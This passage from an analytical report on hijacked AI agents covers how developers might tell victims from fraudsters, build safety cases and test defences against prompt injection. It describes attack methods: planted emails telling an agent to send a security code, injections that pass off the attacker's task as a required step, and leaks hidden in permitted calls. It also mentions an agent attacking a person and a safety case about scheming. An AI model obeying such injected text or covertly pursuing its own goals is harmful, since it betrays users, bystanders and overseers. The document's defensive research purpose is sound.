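Investigators can also try to repeat the event. *AgentSentry* (2026) describes defences that rerun an agent with the outside content weakened or removed. If the agent forwards the statement only when the email is present, the email probably caused the action. But agents don't always behave the same way. Gruber and Hilgert found that the same request for a reminder could make OpenClaw either schedule a job or edit a notes file. Yun and colleagues had one incident suitable for such a test, and it didn't recur in two runs with the suspect text or in two without it.

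A failure to repeat a hijack therefore says little about whether the user is lying. Suppose an injection works 2% of the time. The chance that 50 reruns all fail is:

0.98^50 ≈ 36%

For more than a third of genuine victims, the hijack would then not recur in a rerun. A rerun that does reproduce the hijack doesn't clear the user either, because an injection she planted herself would work just as well as a stranger's.

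Keeping all this evidence reduces privacy. To show what an agent read, someone has to keep the emails, including a friend's letter about his divorce. OpenClaw's files include whole conversations and users' images and voice notes. A list of recipients and times would reveal less, but it couldn't show where an instruction came from. Rerunning the agent may require a copy of much of the mailbox.

Han and colleagues' results suggest that stored conversations are also useful to attackers, and stored attacks can remain dangerous. When Anthropic's staff shared the working prompt in their internal chat, someone pointed out that some of the firm's agents read that chat. A provider could limit these risks by keeping full records for a few weeks, then keeping only a digital fingerprint, a short code that would reveal any later change to the record. The fingerprint could confirm that a user's own copy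 was genuine, but it wouldn't help a victim who hadn't saved a copy.

### Sorting 1,000 harmful actions

A developer who relies on a fairly accurate test can still treat many people unfairly. Suppose a developer investigates 1,000 harmful actions by its agents. Users ordered 900 of them, and the other 100 were hijacks. The test detects injected text in 90% of the hijacks and 5% of the ordered actions, perhaps because some fraudsters receive hostile emails too.

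| | Hijacks | Ordered by users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected text found | 90 | 45 | 135 |
| No injected text found | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The developer marks all 135 actions with injected text as hijacks, but only 90 of them are. The probability that a marked action is a hijack is:

(0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9) = 2/3

The answer depends heavily on how common hijacks are. If they made up half of the 1,000 actions, 450 of the 475 marked actions would be real hijacks, or about 95%. The developer can't easily know in advance how common hijacks are, since it needs the test to identify them.

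If the developer bans the users behind the 865 unmarked actions, it will be right about 99% of the time, but it will also ban ten victims, a tenth of the total. These may well include people like the employee with the pasted prompt, whose records contain no hostile email. Assuming one action per user, banning everyone in this group makes sense only if wrongly banning one victim does less harm than leaving about 85 offenders active. That may be true of a one-day suspension, but it is less likely if the user permanently loses her email and files.

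Appeals would help. If all ten victims and 90 offenders appeal, reviewers have 100 files to examine instead of 865, and one in ten comes from a victim. For appeals to work, victims need to know why the developer banned them and have access to their own records.

The opposite error matters more for compensation. If all 135 marked users claim $2,000 each, the developer pays $270,000. Of that, $90,000 goes to people who ordered the action themselves, and the ten unmarked victims get nothing. Many offenders would have no loss to claim, since a fraudster who emails strangers loses no money. But a user could tell his agent to pay an accomplice and then report a hijack.

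Compensating users for hijacks also gives people a reason to fake them. If offenders planted injected text so that it appeared in half of the actions they ordered, rather than 5%, the test would mark 540 actions as hijacks, but only 90 of them, or one in six, would be real. A developer might therefore use the test to decide which claims to examine first, and ask for more evidence before paying large ones. One user is unlikely to have invented an attack that reached hundreds of inboxes, but a real attack on a single person would lack that evidence.

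The strangers who lost money to fraudulent emails shouldn't have to wait for the answer, which affects only who should repay them.

### Safeguards that work against each other

Training an agent to give the user's word more weight than a stranger's email protects users against attackers who try to hijack their agents. It can also make the agent more obedient to a user who is a fraudster, and it doesn't protect the employee who pasted in a harmful prompt. Anthropic explains that its defences inside the model rely on what the user intends, so when the user enters the harmful instruction herself, a classifier has nothing unusual to detect.

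A developer can answer that an agent can rank its user above emails without obeying the user in everything. The agent can ignore a stranger's emailed instructions and still refuse when its user asks it to impersonate a bank. Refusing works when a request is plainly harmful, but not when the harm depends on a claim the agent can't check, such as the user's claim to own a website they want tested for weaknesses.

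Suspicion of users can also harm real victims. If the developer locks a victim out of her account after a hijack, she can't find out what the agent sent, revoke the attacker's access or warn her contacts. The developer could instead stop the agent from sending anything but let her keep reading her mail. If the user is really a fraudster, this would also stop his next batch of emails, but he could still collect account details from replies to the last one.

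Explanations create a similar conflict. Telling a user which email triggered an alarm helps a victim find the attack and appeal a ban, but it also teaches a fraudster what a convincing fake attack looks like.

Some safeguards avoid the problem because they don't depend on who gave the order. For the pasted prompt, Anthropic concludes that the only reliable defence is to keep the credentials out of the agent's reach and block the connection to the outside address. An inbox agent can't rely entirely on these measures, since people want it to send email. But a daily limit on how many new addresses it can email would slow both a fraudster and a hijacker, though it would also slow a user inviting 200 people to her wedding.

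### Degrees of responsibility or two categories?

These awkward cases are a good reason to judge responsibility by degrees. Gruber and Hilgert suggest sorting an agent's actions into those the user directly instructed, those the agent inferred from an ambiguous instruction, those it started itself and those that remain unclear. Anthropic puts malicious and careless users in one category, "user misuse", because both direct the agent to do something harmful.

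Criminal law also recognises an intermediate case. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) explains that the main US computer-crime statute requires a person to act knowingly or, in some circumstances, intentionally. But courts can treat someone as knowing if she deliberately avoided confirming the facts. A user who stops opening complaints that her agent is spamming strangers is more responsible than one who never received any.

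The argument for two categories is that carelessness is separate from intent. A user who turned off every confirmation may have been foolish, but she didn't want her bank statement stolen. If providers graded victims by how careful they were, they could find fault with almost all of them, since every victim connected an account or clicked on something, and they would have a financial reason to do so. The evidence is also often too poor for fine distinctions. In the test runs that Yun and colleagues drew on, fixed rules for deciding whether an agent's actions were authorised left 277 of 694 runs unresolved, even though the bank was simulated and the researchers had saved the records.

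Two categories, victim and malicious, work better for choosing safeguards, provided the developer can also record that it doesn't know which applies. A user is a victim, even if careless, if she would have stopped the agent had someone plainly told her what it was about to do, and malicious if she would have let it continue. Degrees of carelessness matter more when deciding who pays, and the law already allows for the injured person's own fault.

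A user's responsibility can also change once she learns what her agent is doing. MJ Rathbun's operator may be telling the truth about not ordering the attack on Shambaugh, but that denial doesn't cover what the operator allowed after learning of it. When the agent reported the angry reaction to its post, the operator told it only "you should act more professional", and kept it running for six days after the post appeared.

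## What must a safety case show to protect victim users?

Even after an investigation, a developer often can't tell whether a user ordered a harmful action or was the victim of a hijack. It doesn't need to know this before release, because it can argue separately that the agent is safe enough against malicious users and against hijackers. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments that the system meets them, evidence for those arguments, and the scope where the arguments hold. It treats a system as unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise, so a gap in the case counts against the developer.

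### A claim tree for the inbox agent

A claim tree breaks one large claim into smaller ones that people can check. For an inbox agent, the large claim might be that over the next six months, no group of people will face more risk from the agent than that group's limit. The claim would cover only a specific model version, set of tools (reading, searching, drafting and sending email) and group of users (adults with personal mailboxes). If the claim doesn't cover payments, the agent must be unable to make them.

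| Claim | Scope | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Hijacks: each class of user faces less risk than its limit** | Ordinary and targeted users, counted separately | The next four claims, and estimates of how many hostile emails each class receives |
| Hostile content rarely changes what the agent does | Everything the agent can read, including attachments | Attacks that people and programs design against this agent |
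| When it does, the agent's access limits the damage | Every tool and permission, whatever the user asked for | Permission records, and tests that assume the attacker has fooled the model |
| The user or the developer finds out in time | All hijacks, including concealed ones | Planted attacks, timed from the action to its discovery |
| Someone reverses the loss or pays for it | Money and deleted data, but not leaked secrets | Recovery drills, and money set aside for claims |
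| **Bystanders: hijacks expose them to less risk than their own limit** | The user's contacts, and anyone whose emails the agent reads | Attacks aimed at them, and complaints from people without accounts |
| **Misuse: malicious users add less risk than a separate limit** | People using their own accounts | Harmful requests, jailbreaks and estimates of uplift |

Some invented numbers show how the hijack claims combine. Take a targeted user who receives 100 hostile emails a year, and a limit of one in 1,000 on her yearly chance of losing money for good. A hostile email hijacks the agent 0.1% of the time. The agent's limited access makes nine in ten hijacks harmless, someone discovers 60% of the rest in time, and the developer refunds 80% of the remaining losses. Her yearly risk is about:

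100 × 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08%

This is within the limit, but the multiplication assumes that each safeguard works equally well on the attacks that got past the others, which may not be true. A hijacker who gets around the access limits does so with a permitted action, such as a reply to a known contact, which people are less likely to notice. If they discover only 10% of these attacks in time, the risk rises to 0.18% and the claim fails.

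The result is worse for a leaked bank statement, because discovering the leak late or refunding the user doesn't undo it. Without those two safeguards, the yearly risk of a leak is about 1%, so the developer needs a separate risk limit for privacy.

### How one score can hide a failure

Misuse needs its own branch of the safety case because strong protection against malicious users doesn't protect a user whose agent is hijacked. Suppose a developer tests two agents with 500 harmful requests and 500 prompt injections, and will accept a failure rate of up to 2% on each set.

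| | Harmful requests obeyed | Injections obeyed | Pooled failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 5 (1%) | 45 (9%) | 5% |
| Agent B | 45 (9%) | 5 (1%) | 5% |

Agent A and Agent B have identical pooled scores, but Agent A fails on injections, which puts its users at risk, while Agent B fails on misuse, which puts strangers at risk. The developer could cut Agent A's pooled rate to 3% by adding to the test 1,000 more harmful requests of the kind it refuses 99% of the time, without making its users any safer.

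An average over different injection attacks can mislead in a similar way. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tests whether comparisons between 13 models hold across two attack surfaces, or routes by which an attacker can reach a model.

### Tests with a harmful user and tests with a harmless one

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) tests what agents do for a malicious user. It has 110 harmful tasks, expanded to 440 by varying the detail and adding hints. In one, the user tells the agent to find a passport forger on the dark web and order a fake passport. The agent uses simulated tools. A program checks whether the agent emailed the right address, and a language model judges only whether the email asks for the passport.

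Each harmful task has a harmless counterpart, such as reporting a lost passport to a consulate, which helps distinguish agents that refuse a task from agents that can't do it. Many leading 2024 models complied with a large number of the harmful tasks without a jailbreak.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests agents that work for a harmless user but read hostile content. It combines 97 ordinary tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 test cases. For example, the user asks how many appointments she has today, while planted text tells the agent to send a security code to the attacker. A program then checks the simulated mailbox to see whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's. In 2024, attacks succeeded less than 25% of the time against the best-performing agents, and 8% of the time with an added attack detector.

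More capable models tended to be easier to attack in that test. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that weaker models often failed to carry out the attacker's task even when the injection fooled them. A low attack success rate can therefore reflect incompetence, and attacks could succeed more often if the developer switches to a more capable model. A low harm score on AgentHarm can also reflect incompetence, since an agent must complete the harmful task to score highly.

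OS-Harm, a 2025 benchmark for agents that operate a computer through its screen, covers both harmful users and injected content. A developer that uses it should report the two results separately. According to a comparison by Dziemian and colleagues, none of these three benchmarks tests whether an attack stays concealed, so the claim about finding out in time needs other evidence.

AgentHarm and AgentDojo are old for such a fast-moving field, but researchers still use them. *StepGuard* (2026), which presents a method for checking an agent's actions before they happen, uses both alongside a newer benchmark called AgentDyn. Some of the outside instructions in AgentDyn are helpful, so an agent can't do well by ignoring them all.

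### What do 3,000 failed attacks prove?

Suppose a developer tries 3,000 attacks and none succeeds. The true success rate could still be above zero. If it were 0.1%, the chance of seeing no successes would be:

(1 − 0.001)^3000 ≈ 5%

At any higher rate, a test with no successes would be even less likely, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. As a rule of thumb, this upper bound is 3 divided by the number of trials. In the earlier example, protecting targeted users required a success rate of about 0.01% per hostile email. To show that, the developer would need about 30,000 trials without a success.

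The calculation requires independent trials. If the developer wrote 30 hostile emails and ran each one 100 times, and each email either always works or never does, it has only 30 independent trials and the bound is nearly 10%.

In OpenAI's test of its always-on agents, the upper bound on the attack success rate depends heavily on what counts as a trial. No attack succeeded in 100 runs, which gives a bound of about 3% per run. Counting the 166 attacks in each inbox separately gives 16,600 trials and, if those were independent, a bound of about 0.02% per attack.

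These bounds apply only to attacks like the ones in the test. Such calculations suit a component that fails at random, but an attacker whose email doesn't work can rewrite it.

In adaptive testing, testers design their attacks around the defence. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, used adaptive attacks against 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

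One of the defences, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model doesn't lose track of it. Another, spotlighting, marks off parts of the text so that the model can tell what to trust. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, but Nasr and colleagues used a search program that kept revising its attacks, and it succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Repeating the user's request doesn't help against one successful attack, which presented the attacker's task as a step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted.

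Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power, and many criminals will have less. Newer models also resist attacks better. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, had one language model write attacks on an agent and improve them using feedback. They report that the attacks succeeded about 5% of the time against GPT-5, and 30% when four attempts counted as one trial. Four attempts at 5% could give at most 20%, so the two figures must be measured differently. Attacks developed on small open models didn't transfer to GPT-5. But attacks written to work on many tasks did at least as well as those written for one, so an attacker may not need to know what the user will ask.

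A developer can't assume its testers have found most of the attacks. In the Arena competition, successful attacks rose roughly in proportion to attempts against every model, with no sign of levelling off. If a developer fixes 40 attacks while its testers are still finding new ones at the same rate, it has little reason to think few remain. Its safety case should state how long the testers had, what they knew about the defence, and whether they were still succeeding when they stopped.

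### What can the agent do once the attacker has fooled it?

The claim about access assumes that some attacks will fool the model. The evidence for it has to cover individual actions as well as account access, because a valid credential doesn't determine which actions an agent may take. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives the same warning.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and others introduced in 2025, divides the agent's work between two models. One receives the user's request but none of the emails, and writes a short program to carry it out. The other reads the emails but has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program, tracks where each piece of information came from, and checks the developer's rules before every tool call.

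When the user asks for a summary of her inbox, the program fetches the emails, has the second model summarise them, and shows her the result. It contains no step for sending email, and a stranger's hidden line can't add one. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, an injection can change a value in the program but can't instruct the model that writes the program.

An attacker can still do harm by changing a value the agent uses. If the user asks the agent to pay her latest invoice, the account number has to come from an email, which an attacker may have written. CaMeL's interpreter tracks where the number came from, so a rule can require her approval before any payment to that account. How well CaMeL protects users depends on these rules.

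CaMeL seems to lose little performance on AgentDojo, the standard test. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that it stops nearly all of the test's injections while completing a comparable share of tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the loss of performance "comparatively modest" and predicts that it will shrink as models get better at planning. But the loss may fall mainly on the most useful requests. For example, an agent can't easily plan how to "deal with whatever my accountant has sent" before reading the accountant's email. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) says more generally that formal limits on actions give strong guarantees but make agents less flexible.

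CaMeL also leaves some attacks open. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) observes that CaMeL trusts the user's prompt. It would therefore carry out a fraudster's instructions, and it might not have protected the Anthropic employee who pasted in a hostile prompt. It also doesn't deal with side channels, where an attacker learns something from how the agent behaves, such as whether it opens a particular link. An attacker can still get the second model to write a false summary that leaves out a contract deadline.

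Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is simpler. Within one session, an agent that works without supervision may have at most two of these properties:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy content.
- **B:** it can reach private data or sensitive systems.
- **C:** it can change things or communicate with the outside.

An ordinary inbox agent has all three, and Meta describes what it would lose by giving up each one. Without A, it reads email only from trusted senders, so it can't help with messages from strangers. Without B, it can't access the user's real mailbox, so it suits only something like a test environment. With C restricted, it can send new emails only to trusted recipients or after a person approves the draft. The last version keeps the most useful features, but it may depend on users reading what they approve. Meta doesn't measure how many tasks each version would fail to complete.

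An agent that reads messages only from trusted senders can also be exposed to an attack, because a trusted sender's agent may be hijacked. Meta's own example of a hijack includes phishing messages to the user's friends. If a friend's agent treats the user as a trusted sender, it will read those messages.

Meta warns that its rule doesn't cover false information in an agent's reply, so the missing deadline could get past this design too. An agent can also leak a secret by putting it inside a call it is allowed to make. *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (2026) proposes software that stops agents from acting out of order, for example by releasing code before a person has approved it, but it doesn't stop this kind of leak.

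Engineers can test access limits without guessing the attacker's wording. They can replace the model that reads the emails with a program that does as much harm as the permissions allow. If ordinary software limits that program to ten emails a day, sent only to existing contacts and without attachments, no hijacker can do more through the same tools. The engineers still have to check the software that enforces the limits for errors.

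### Time to repair the damage

When a harm is reversible, the developer needs to know for how long. A bank may be able to recall a payment within hours, and a mail service may keep deleted messages for a month. Damage can also build up quickly. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2012 accident in which faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

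A developer can allow time to notice a hijacked agent by holding its emails to new addresses for ten minutes before sending them. To measure whether anyone would notice a hijack in that time, the developer could plant harmless attacks in the mailboxes of volunteers who don't know when the test will happen. It should count discoveries by users and by its own monitors separately, since users often see very little of what an agent does.

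These checks go out of date when the agent changes. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (2026) recommends repeating checks after a change to the model, its tools or its permissions, so that the owner catches failures while recovery is still possible. The paper is about ordinary faults, but the same schedule would suit checks for hijacks.

A safety case that claims someone will pay for losses must show that the money is available. If the developer expects 20,000 victims a year to lose $2,000 each, it needs $40 million a year in reserves or insurance. Recovery drills can show whether staff are able to restore a mailbox and how many payments they stop.

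Bystanders need separate tests because a measure that protects the user may put them at risk. If the agent can message only the user's existing contacts, a hijacker will find it harder to send her bank statement to a stranger but can still write to people who trust her. One of AgentDojo's attacks makes the agent send a phishing link to a colleague called Alice. Developers could count attacks like this separately from those that harm the user. They should also let people like Alice report an email without opening an account.

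### Can a general-purpose agent have a complete safety case?

People can ask a general-purpose agent to do almost anything, and no developer can test every task. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that methods for anticipating misuse are immature, especially for systems whose abilities depend on their prompts and tools. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026) argues that evidence about predictive policing accumulated because each system had a narrow task, which general-purpose AI lacks. If a safety case needs a fixed scope, it may never be complete for a general-purpose agent.

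Buhl and colleagues reply that a safety case needn't be tied to one use. It can cover a wide release in which many people use the system in open-ended ways, provided the developer specifies who has access and how. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) adds that the case should state what falls outside its scope and how the system may change while the claim applies.

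A developer can define a scope this wide, but it then needs evidence that covers all of it. The objection is strongest against the claim that hostile content rarely changes the agent's actions, because attack success varies from task to task. It is much weaker against the claim about access. An agent that can't send attachments can't send them during any task, including tasks nobody thought of. So a developer that doesn't know how people will use its agent can define the scope by permissions and rely mainly on limiting access. This won't work for an agent with full control of someone's computer, because its permissions rule out very little. The objection then succeeds unless the developer removes some of that access.

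*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests another way to set a boundary, borrowed from the car industry. Developers define the conditions in which they have assessed an agent, and the agent halts, refuses or asks for help when it is outside those conditions. The paper lists 52 candidate uses in finance alone. This approach could work for honest requests, but a hijacked model may not reliably detect that it has crossed the boundary, so ordinary software should enforce it where possible.

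Even a well-defined scope won't stay accurate for long. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) argues that traditional safety cases assume a fairly stable system and fairly stable evidence, and that AI agents undermine both assumptions. It concludes that such cases are "not obsolete", but that developers must keep track of what would invalidate them. A new tool, a new kind of attack, or more hostile email than the developer had estimated would invalidate the inbox agent's case.

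### What safety engineers object to

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise safety cases for advanced AI from the standpoint of older industries such as aviation. They argue that AI developers mostly try to show at release that they couldn't find anything wrong. Aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and test flights are only part of the evidence. Feakins and colleagues want developers to identify hazards early, remove the ones they can, reduce the others, and name someone who decides whether to accept the remaining risk. They want this work to continue until the system is withdrawn.

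The criticism applies well to hijacks, because letting one model both read strangers' emails and send the user's documents is a design decision that is much easier to change before millions of people rely on the product. A developer that first considers the problem in its final tests may be able to do little more than add warnings and filters.

Feakins and colleagues also question the narrow focus on catastrophes. One definition they discuss counts only harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or billions of dollars. If hijackers stole $2,000 from each of 10,000 users, the total would be $20 million, far too little to meet that definition.

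Earlier work answers part of the criticism. Buhl and colleagues use release as their main example but note that safety cases can also inform development, and the developer Clymer and colleagues describe keeps testing for misuse after release. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that some earlier papers discuss the whole life of a system, but think they don't cover it in enough depth. They are right that testing the inbox agent after release can't replace deciding beforehand what access to give it.

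No developer or institute appears to have published a safety case that covers hijacks. Google DeepMind has published one on scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer didn't intend. Six outside reviewers, including Barrett and colleagues, each spent about a day a week reviewing it for three months. They praised its clear structure, but they couldn't tell whether "the model" included its tools and memory, or whether "internal deployment" extended to all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They also wanted the developer to explain what behaviour would invalidate the case. A hijack case with the same gaps would be of little use to a victim user, because the damage depends on which tools the agent has and whose mailbox it can open.
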